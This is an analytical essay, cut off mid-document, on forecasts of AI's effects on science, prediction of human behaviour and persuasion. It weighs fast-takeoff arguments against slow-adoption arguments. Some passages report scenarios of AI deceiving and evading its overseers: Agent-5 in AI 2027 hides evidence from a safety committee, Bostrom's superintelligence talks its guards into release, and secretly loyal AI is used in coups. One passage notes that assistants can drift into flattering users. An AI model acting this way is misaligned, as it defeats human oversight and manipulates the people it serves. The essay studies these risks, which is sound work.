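# AI for scientific discovery, social prediction and persuasion: which capabilities could emerge and what would follow for society

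## What the three capabilities are and how their effects are forecast

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now used in scientific research, in forecasting what individuals and groups will do, and in changing minds through conversation and other generated content. Analysts disagree about how far each ability will develop and how it would affect science, elections and public institutions. Most of these systems are large language models ("models" for short), which learn from large amounts of text and can write, reason and converse. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or the controls of a laboratory robot, to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction.

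### Levels of ability

A claim that AI "does science" can mean several things. Suppose a biologist wants to know why a wheat fungus has stopped responding to a fungicide. At the simplest level, a model searches the literature and summarises forty papers on resistance. A more able model proposes a hypothesis, such as that the fungus pumps the chemical out of its cells. Testing this requires choosing which strains to compare, at what doses and with how many repeats. When a machine makes those choices, researchers call it automated experiment design. Execution is the physical work, such as pipetting and incubating, and robots can do some of it. Interpretation means deciding whether strains edited to lack the pump died because the fungicide stayed in their cells or because the edit itself had weakened them. In the most advanced case, a self-driving laboratory, software and robots run the whole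 cycle unattended, and each result determines the next experiment.

These steps differ in difficulty because models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and parts of mathematics. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, lists forming hypotheses and designing experiments among the tasks that are hard to check and therefore much harder to master, though it reports early signs of progress.

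Social prediction is easiest for group averages, such as the share of pensioners in a district who will vote. Errors about individuals cancel out in an average, which is why an insurer can know roughly how many of 10,000 drivers will crash without knowing which ones. Personal traits, such as whether someone is anxious or leans left, are harder to predict. Life events, such as losing a job within four years, are harder still because they also depend on employers, illness and luck. One person's response to a given message is the hardest to predict. To know whether a leaflet will change a woman's vote, a forecaster needs to know how she would vote with it and without it, and only one of the two ever happens.

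The simplest form of persuasion is a single written text that is the same for every reader. In a conversation, the model can answer an individual's objections. A sustained campaign lasts for weeks, involves choosing whom to contact and when, and faces opponents who respond. It may also use personalisation, which draws on social prediction to fit a message to what the sender knows about the recipient.

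### From capability to effect

An AI capability changes society in several steps. Capability is what a system can do in a test, and deployment is who uses it and for what. The effect is the difference this use makes in the world. Institutions then respond. A journal might change its rules for submissions, an election authority might require labels on adverts, or a regulator might demand new safeguards once models reach a set level of ability. These responses in turn change deployment.

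Each link depends on different factors, so a result about one is weak evidence about the next. An experiment may show that a model shifts the opinions of people paid to talk to it, but it doesn't show whether a party would buy the service, whether voters would open the chat, or whether anyone would vote differently in the election.

The gap between what AI can do and how much people use it is measurable. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of workers and compared their use of AI with "exposure scores", which estimate how much of a job AI could help with. The scores explained some of the variation in use but far from all of it. In most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers used AI at all, even though colleagues who did very similar work used it. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), an analysis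 of 207,000 research sessions with the company's model, also compares use with capability.

We also can't infer the size of the effect from heavy use alone. Anthropic is about as far along in adopting AI as any firm, and by August 2026 its interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that output per person had risen, but that reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Human attention had become the bottleneck, limiting the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps became.

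### Experiments, and the terms for reading them

The firmest evidence about any single link comes from a randomised experiment. Researchers assign people by lot to receive something or not, so that the groups differ on average only in that respect and a later difference between them has a known cause. Suppose 2,000 voters take part. Half talk for ten minutes with a model that argues for a new railway, and half talk with it about cooking. Afterwards 54% of the railway group support the line, against 50% of the cooking group. The persuasion effect is 4 percentage points, the plain difference between the two percentages. (A headline could also call it an 8% increase in support, which sounds like twice as much.)

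When people answer on a scale, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread around their average. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 5-point shift is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. This lets readers compare studies that used different scales.

Studies of prediction use correlations and held-out data. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. Pupils' marks in mathematics and physics might correlate at 0.6, and their marks and house numbers at about 0. A correlation alone does not show that one quantity causes the other. Held-out data are cases that researchers use only to test a system, not to build it. With records on 10,000 people, a team might build the system with 8,000 of them and test it on the other 2,000, because a system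 tested on the records used to build it can score well by memorising them.

Keeping test data separate from training data is difficult with models trained on much of the internet. Several papers report that models forecast world events as well as the best human forecasters, but they tested the models on questions whose outcomes were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, does not accept these results as conclusive and notes that many of the papers acknowledge leakage, meaning that information about the outcome may have reached the model.

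Experiments are limited as a forecasting tool because they test existing models on volunteers, usually over a short period. They cannot test a system that does not exist yet or a parliament's reaction to it.

### Extending a trend

Analysts who want to look further ahead often measure the same thing in successive models and extend the trend. The best-known trend comes from the evaluation organisation METR, which times skilled humans on software tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. The Government Office for Science cites METR's figures of roughly 4 minutes for March 2024 and 12 hours for February 2026, and a doubling time of about seven months.

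Those numbers are inconsistent. Going from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months takes between seven and eight doublings, or about one every three months. The forecast depends heavily on which pace is used. Starting from 12 hours and doubling every seven months, models at the end of 2030 would handle tasks of about 3,700 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. At the faster pace, they would handle tasks of thousands of years, which is hard to interpret. The trend also covers only tidy software tasks with checkable answers, so it provides no evidence about how well AI can predict or persuade voters, and little about how well it can study fungi.

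Forecasters who rely on such trends often revise their forecasts. The AI Futures researchers first used METR's measurements to estimate when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a changed model that gives slightly earlier dates. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that two members of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

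### Asking experts

Surveys can cover questions that have no trend line. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters". According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

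The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a forecasting round from April and May 2026. One question concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and expected it in 2050 if it comes. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. The experts' range was wide, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

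Experts can underestimate AI progress even over short periods. In one survey, the median expert forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

The wording of questions is another weak point. After the panel's first round, readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* noticed that it had misreported a result, and the institute corrected it. The question had asked panellists to predict a later judgement by the panel, not how likely they themselves thought an outcome was. The 2026 AGI question has a similar form, since it asks when most panellists will agree that AGI exists.

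Forecasts depend at least as much on who answers. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked US adults and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

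Park Junghwan's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the method. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel in August 2026, and 1,334 employees answered an internal poll. The adults, but not the employees, could choose "don't know"; 12 to 21% did so, depending on the question, and the analysis excluded those answers. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the adults' figure was 44%, up from 39%.

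Anthropic's staff know the technology unusually well, but they also have a stake in its success, so neither figure is a neutral estimate. The survey is more useful for showing where the two groups disagreed, which was mostly over future capability and how much time AI saves. They largely agreed on what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

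The staff's optimism about a single great discovery by 2030 is compatible with the experts' forecast of 2050 for a system that beats strong professionals in every office job.

### Scenarios: the UK government's set for 2030

Scenarios describe several possible futures instead of forecasting one. Analysts pick the factors that matter most and are least certain, then combine them in different ways to produce futures against which planners can test policies. The Government Office for Science, which advises UK ministers, built its June 2026 scenarios on six "critical uncertainties". It scored each from 1 to 5 across the range it considered plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means systems well beyond those of 2026. A 5 for security means that AI systems mostly behave as intended.

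| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The capability column has only three values because the five stories share three trajectories. If progress slows, AI in 2030 contributes to drug discovery and new materials but remains poor at producing novel insights, and it has a basic understanding of people. If progress continues at its current rate, AI matches an average human at most cognitive tasks and supplies several of the insights behind major advances in biotechnology, materials and energy. Its agents understand people well enough to sustain working relationships. If progress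 accelerates, AI outperforms experts at almost everything and achieves decades' worth of breakthroughs in years. These include hundreds of new drugs, although clinical trials are still a bottleneck despite being faster than ever.

None of the three trajectories covers the persuasion of voters. It appears in only one story, Slow Burn, where hostile states deploy large numbers of agents before elections to converse persuasively with voters online. The story describes a loss of trust in information and democratic processes, but includes no claim that election results changed. Slow Burn is the future with the least capable AI, which implies that the office's analysts thought such a campaign needed no great advance. Its absence from the other stories means little, because the analysts warn that a point made in one scenario may apply to all. Social prediction has no axis of its own, and the closest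 material is the remarks about understanding people.

In the table, the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have equally capable AI but different effects on employment. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment holds steady, while in Transformation Economy, firms automate so quickly that unemployment reaches recession levels.

The office acknowledges the method's limits. It attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. It generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, though it concedes that law, culture or restricted access could prevent this. It also leaves out any intervention by the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies against each future. That is sensible for planning, but it means the scenarios omit a large part of how society will respond.

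An earlier set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), shows how fast such work becomes outdated. The office prepared it quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, after consulting more than 70 experts. The office still counted labour displacement as part of adoption then, which left five uncertainties. Combining their extremes gave 32 possible scenarios. Analysts cut these to 13, and experts voted for the final five. The office deliberately left out any largely favourable future.

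By 2026 it had added a scenario, Augmented Growth, for balance. It had also renamed "AI Disappoints" as Slow Burn, because it judged AI unlikely to disappoint conclusively even if the highest capabilities took longer. Mass misinformation and disinformation came first among the risks in the earlier key findings. The risks in the 2026 key findings are cyberattacks, the misuse of scientific capabilities, systems outside human control and human dependence on AI, while disinformation appears only in the scenarios and annexes.

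## The view that large capabilities will soon bring large effects

Some people who build AI systems or study their risks take seriously a future like the Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario, in which decades' worth of breakthroughs happen within years. They include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. They disagree about whether the result will be good, but they reason in much the same way.

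### The argument in five premises

1. AI will soon surpass people at nearly all intellectual work. If the trend of the past decade continues, Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), AI will within a few years be "better than humans at essentially everything".
2. Companies can copy such a system and run it fast. Amodei's earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".
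3. More intelligence produces much more of what matters. For the key discoveries in biology, Amodei thinks "the returns to intelligence are high". Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, guesses that persuasive ability also has "lots of room for growth".
4. Obstacles in the outside world delay the effects without preventing them. Over time, Amodei writes, intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors".
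5. Somebody will want to use the ability. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, calls persuasion a "natural, profitable, easy-to-train-for application" of AI.

If all five claims hold, large effects follow within years. The argument depends most on the claim that more intelligence produces much more of what matters, because without it a datacentre full of geniuses could think very quickly but change little. For science, Amodei supports this claim with the history of discovery. Persuasion has no comparable record, and the case for it rests mostly on analogies and guesses.

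### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and can operate laboratory equipment through a computer. He stresses that it would not only analyse data but also design experiments, direct people or robots to run them, and invent new methods of measurement. Many biologists doubt that AI can do much for their field because they think it can't improve the data they give it, but Amodei expects powerful AI to produce better data through this work.

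How much this speeds up research depends on what else is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and Amodei asks what would run out if intelligence were plentiful. He lists five limits:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster because a scientist is clever, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
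- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, including laws, the rules for clinical trials and their own reluctance to change habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

All but the last of these constraints can loosen with time. For instance, an AI might develop experiments on cells that answer questions scientists now need live animals to study.

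Amodei bases his estimate on the claim that biologists have made about one major discovery a year, usually a technique for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries have driven more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks powerful AI could produce such discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

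He gives several reasons for believing that talent limits the rate. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. Successful projects often began small and unpromising. And most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

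This evidence is suggestive, but it has other explanations. Researchers who make one great discovery also attract money, equipment and good students, any of which could help them make the next. The missed opportunity in CRISPR is obvious only because somebody eventually found it. Amodei's figure also assumes that the rest of biology speeds up as much as the major discoveries do, and he does say that it "mostly follows" from them. If the major discoveries account for half of progress and only that half speeds up tenfold, a decade yields 55 years of progress instead of 100.

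Amodei stops at a tenfold speed-up because some experiments must happen in sequence and take a fixed time. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers even this too cautious. The commenter argues that AI would bring many times more thought to each obstacle than civilisation has ever spent on any topic, and doesn't see how anyone can be confident that there is no way round it.

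Clinical trials are the obvious obstacle to rapid progress in medicine. Amodei attributes much of their slowness to the drugs' small effects, since it takes a huge study to show that a medicine extends life by a few months. Trials go faster when a treatment works very well, as with the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which won approval in nine months. He imagines a process of about a year per drug, with many drugs in trials at once. He thinks the results could include a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths and a human lifespan of about 150 years, though he calls the list unrigorous and expects its details to be wrong.

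The 2026 essay adds that AI may advance quickly because it is helping to build its own successors. AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code in January 2026, and Amodei thought it might be only one to two years before one generation of AI could build the next by itself. In 2024 he had said that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In the 2026 essay he said it was possibly one to two years away, though perhaps much further.

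The best-known description of such a loop is the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. By September 2027, its fictional company, OpenBrain, runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher at about 50 times human thinking speed, equivalent to the labour of 15 million people. Even in this scenario, the company's algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast as before, because it lacks the computing power to test all the ideas.

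### How persuasion entered the argument

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six abilities that could help a machine already far more intelligent than people gain power, including hacking, technological research and social manipulation. A machine capable of social manipulation would model human psychology well enough to recruit supporters, talk its guards into releasing it or persuade governments to adopt its plans.

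In a November 2020 essay, Kokotajlo argued that persuasion tools could change society while AI is still narrow and has no goals of its own. He described software that analyses audiences, feeds that select what people read, chatbots that argue directly, and "coaches" that tell a human persuader what to say next. Most of these already existed in weak form. He expected them to improve because a system can learn from millions of conversations, whereas a human propagandist gets slow and noisy feedback.

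He thinks small improvements could matter because ideas spread from person to person. He gives the example of a tool that makes an idea spread 10% better. If that advantage applies each time people pass the idea on, after ten rounds it would reach about 2.6 times as many new people per round as it otherwise would.

Kokotajlo himself expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, so that public reasoning would deteriorate but not collapse. He gave only a 5% chance that this problem would prove more important than AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

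A year later, Barnes tried to specify how persuasive a system would have to be. The essay, which draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, defines three levels of persuasiveness. For each level, it gives the probability that about $100 million of dedicated effort could produce such a system at least a year before AI can plan strategically over long periods.

| System | What it achieves with about half of the people who use it | Probability |
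|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | They trust it above other sources for the next few days, although they know it may be lying | 15% |
| Companion | After some months it influences their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | They prefer its advice to their friends' and let it filter their news | 30% |

Barnes calls the numbers "very made-up", but the reasoning behind them is more useful. Short messages from strangers rarely change minds, and people probably evolved to resist easy manipulation. About 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Friends and partners have more influence, but until now nobody could give millions of people a new friend with chosen opinions. An AI could do this, and it could be trained by talking to people who then report what they think. At $20 an hour, $100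 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations. Barnes concedes that these reports are a poor training signal, since people may not act on what they say or still believe it a month later.

The risk can arise without anyone intending it. A company that trains an assistant on customers' ratings may end up with one that tells people what they want to hear and strengthens whatever they already believe.

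Altman brought the idea to a much larger audience. In a post on 25 October 2023, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, he predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". He gave no argument for the prediction, but the post drew 3.7 million views and press coverage such as Lee's *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (2023).

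A commenter on *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do*, another LessWrong post, guesses the opposite order, with AI becoming superhuman at mathematics long before it becomes superhuman at persuasion. A computer can check a proof, but a persuader may have to wait a long time to learn whether someone has really changed their mind. Events so far support the mathematics part of this guess. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems, and the models have advanced a great deal since.

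In *AI 2027*, the outcome depends on an AI persuading a small committee rather than voters. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their most advanced AI is working against them, but a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. The AI's successor, Agent-5, then reads the company's messages and emails and works out what evidence would make the committee stop. It ensures that no such evidence appears and that the committee sees reassuring results. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this a fairly easy task of persuasion, because the members had already decided that things were probably fine. The scenario therefore needs an AI that can change a few overworked people's decisions by controlling what they see, which is a much weaker premise than mass persuasion.

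### How prediction and persuasion work together

Campaigns waste money when they talk to the wrong people or say the wrong thing, and prediction could help with both. Suppose a party can afford to contact 100,000 of a region's million voters, and 5% of all voters are persuadable. Contacting people at random would reach about 5,000 persuadable voters. If a system trained on personal data can produce a list on which 20% are persuadable, the same budget would reach 20,000.

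The party could then test thousands of versions of its message on simulated voters, including digital twins, which are models given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. If the best version wins over 6% of movable voters instead of 3%, it doubles the number of votes gained. Better targeting had already multiplied that number by four, so together they raise the gain from 150 votes to 1,200.

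Automated experiment design adds a feedback loop in which software checks predictions against people's real responses, then chooses the next message and the next group to test it on. Self-driving laboratories work the same way, but here the subjects are members of the public.

Kokotajlo described parts of this process in 2020. He imagined a system that had learned, from similar conversations, which sequence of topics would make a person receptive to an argument a week later. He also noted that someone who stole a copy of an AI could experiment on it until they found the inputs that swayed it. Nobody can copy a person, but someone with an accurate digital twin of that person could run similar experiments on it.

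Such a combination might not need superhuman eloquence. Kastner wrote a scenario in which an AI that is superhuman at politics helps a company's chief executive rise to political power. Kastner has since tentatively argued that a less demanding combination might be enough, one that includes the political skill of the best humans and extremely good information about what everyone involved wants and knows.

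The gains multiply only if each part works. If the party's list is no better than chance, the 1,200 votes fall to 300. If the simulated voters respond differently from real ones, testing may select a worse message. Kastner's scenario also comes closer to requiring a particular senator to cast a particular vote, which is very different from shifting the average of a big group, as in this example.

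### Why power might concentrate

Kokotajlo expects unequal access to persuasion tools, though he accepts that the balance between ideologies might stay the same if all of them had equally good tools. Large movements have more money and data to build the tools, which improve with use, so an early lead would tend to grow. He predicts fewer and more powerful ideologies, each with less internal dissent.

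AI companies already hold several of the advantages. In a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei points out that they control the datacentres and the best models, and that some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. He warns that AI companies, including his own, could use their products to "brainwash" users, and he calls for close scrutiny of how these companies are governed.

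AI could also help people seize power by means other than persuasion. People who seize power usually need soldiers, officials and technicians to obey them, and any of these can refuse. AI systems that did the same work would remove this check. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson considers heads of state who command AIs loyal only to them or who have exclusive access to the technology. Companies could also attempt a coup, using systems secretly loyal to their makers.

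Concentration might then be hard to reverse. Barnes describes a "point of no return", after which the people who control persuasive systems can also corrupt any attempt to check whether AI tells the truth. Trustworthy assistants and filters could protect people who adopt them before persuasive systems arrive. The order in which the two arrive would therefore matter as much as how good either becomes.

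Amodei's 2024 remedy would also concentrate power. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a clear lead in AI and block or delay its rivals' access to chips. The coalition would use its lead to counter propaganda and gain military superiority, and would share the benefits with countries that joined. For people worried about unequal access, this raises the question of who would restrain the coalition.

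### Who expects benefit, who expects danger, and what would change their minds

People who expect mainly benefits are usually thinking of science. Amodei thinks AI will by its nature improve health, because almost everybody gains from a cure and people generally use new medicines once they are available. He sees no such tendency in politics, where AI can help both sides and may give autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. In October 2025, Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that discovering new science would be the most important thing AI does (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler).

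Kokotajlo, Barnes and Davidson write mainly about danger but differ on its source. In *AI 2027* the AI seizes control, while Davidson is concerned with people who use AI to take power. Barnes thinks the threat from persuasion is perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from misaligned AI.

Few of these writers say exactly what would refute their view. Amodei comes closest, writing that AI may not advance as fast as he imagines. His argument about biology implies a further test. If major discoveries in biology still come about once a year several years after powerful AI arrives, then a lack of intelligence was not what limited progress. An early shortage of new medicines would be weaker evidence, since clinical trials take time.

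*AI 2027* predicts an AI as good as the best human coder in March 2027 and one better than people at every cognitive task in December 2027. Missed dates would count against the predicted speed, but they wouldn't show that such an AI, once built, couldn't manipulate a committee.

In a reply to Barnes about persuasion, Kokotajlo asked for data on how the cost of censorship and the effectiveness of propaganda have changed over time, and on how much either matters compared with face-to-face conversation. He also described a world he considered dangerous even without impressive chatbots, in which by 2026 AI had cut the cost of censorship a hundredfold and doubled the effect of partisan media. If those quantities barely change as AI improves, his argument is much weaker. Barnes's version would also be weaker if strategic planning arrived soon after persuasive AI, because manipulation would then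 be only one tool of a more dangerous system.

Altman told Cowen that GPT-5 showed "tiny glimmers" of new science and that there was a chance GPT-6 could "really do it". GPT-6 has since come out, so his expectation can now be tested against its research performance.

Altman fears that a model in conversation with the whole world might subtly convince everyone of something without anyone intending it. This fear is harder to test, because if nearly everyone talks to the same model, hardly anyone is left to form a comparison group. Cowen answered that, as a professor, he finds people hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

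## The view that bottlenecks, chance and human resistance will limit the effects

There are three arguments for expecting smaller or slower effects than Amodei and Kokotajlo do. Cowen doubts that people are easy to persuade. The other two arguments are that organisations take decades to absorb a new technology and that social events involve too much chance for anyone to predict them well. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the others. For example, hospitals might adopt AI very slowly while chatbots change votes, because chatbots don't need hospitals to reach voters.

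### Slow adoption

The best-known argument about adoption is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

They divide the route from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations, habits and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give software as an example: language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and early adopters use it to make simple apps. Each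 stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not speed up the later stages.

Safety is one limit on AI's effects. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to check. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

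Reorganisation also takes time. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

The limit that matters most for Amodei's argument is that AI must sometimes learn from the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, her debate with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra splits this limit in two: developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to new drugs and economic policies, which require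 experiments on people. They think societies won't, and shouldn't, let such experiments multiply quickly.

They cite figures from August 2024, when 40% of US adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

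### Replies, and the evidence of 2026

Critics of the essay question whether the past is a good guide. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that AI's effects can be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. *Lab vs. Life*, another response to the essay, discusses the possibility that an AI trained on programming develops general skills, such as planning, and then masters other fields with little feedback from them. If so, developers wouldn't need to repeat the slow feedback loop used to develop self-driving cars in every industry.

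Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks much depends on recursive self-improvement, the loop in that scenario in which AI builds better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as a law or a shortage of patients for a trial. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) repeats that the framework holds unless there is some such break with the past.

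Events in 2026 have made that condition more important. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #193* that by November Anthropic was telling investors it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The essay's judgement that AI had only a modest effect on real software engineering has also held up poorly, at least at the companies that build AI.

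Narayanan and Kapoor have been testing the question themselves. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers set out the papers' research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The researchers judged the results and firmly rejected both. The agents had some impressive ideas but soon dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left over half of their budget for model use unspent. When automated reviewers pointed out problems, the agents added caveats instead of changing course.

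Two papers are a very small sample. The judges also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for one side of this debate, and they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. However, some other evidence supports the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, METR still finds exponential progress on tasks with checkable answers but finds that AI falls short on open-ended work that needs judgement.

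Agents have done better on some practical jobs. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent made two errors, and a person had to step in for only one of them.

The two writers now put more emphasis on removing bottlenecks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a research organisation for this purpose. They criticise people who point out that clinical trials take years without asking whether society can make testing faster. This brings them closer to Amodei, but he expects more capable AI to do much of the work of speeding up trials. Kapoor and colleagues think institutions have to reform themselves, which they may not do.

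### Whether more papers mean more discoveries

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, apply the idea of bottlenecks to research. The number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they cite, stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox. Such growth should have produced far more discoveries if a shortage of papers were holding science back. They compare using AI to write more papers with adding lanes to a motorway when the queue is at the tollbooth.

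More papers may even do harm. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas are less likely to gain wide attention in fields that publish more. Researchers can read only so much, and when there are too many papers they tend to rely on well-known work. Universities and funders add to the problem when they reward scientists for the number of papers they publish.

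The paradox has more than one possible explanation, with opposite implications for AI. *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (Ritter, 2026) describes two possible reasons why each researcher now contributes less to economic growth. Funding agencies and universities may be working badly, or discoveries may have become harder to make as knowledge has accumulated. If institutions are to blame, making papers easier to produce will add to the problem. If discoveries are harder, each one takes more thought, which Amodei expects AI to supply.

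*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, found that scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and spending most of that time on more research. Nearly half of the 637 US and UK researchers surveyed also had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, which is some evidence that testing is a bottleneck. These are scientists' own estimates, and Google sells AI, although the backlog finding does not help promote it. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists other delays that AI does not remove, including laboratory work, approvals, hiring and peer review.

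People who expect large effects can reply that this describes AI as an office assistant. The AI Amodei describes would also run the experiments, and so work through the backlog.

In mathematics, the claim that AI adds papers without adding breakthroughs no longer holds. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. But the proof is weak evidence about how much AI will speed up medicine, because mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to enrol, and a computer can check their results.

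### Chance and missing detail

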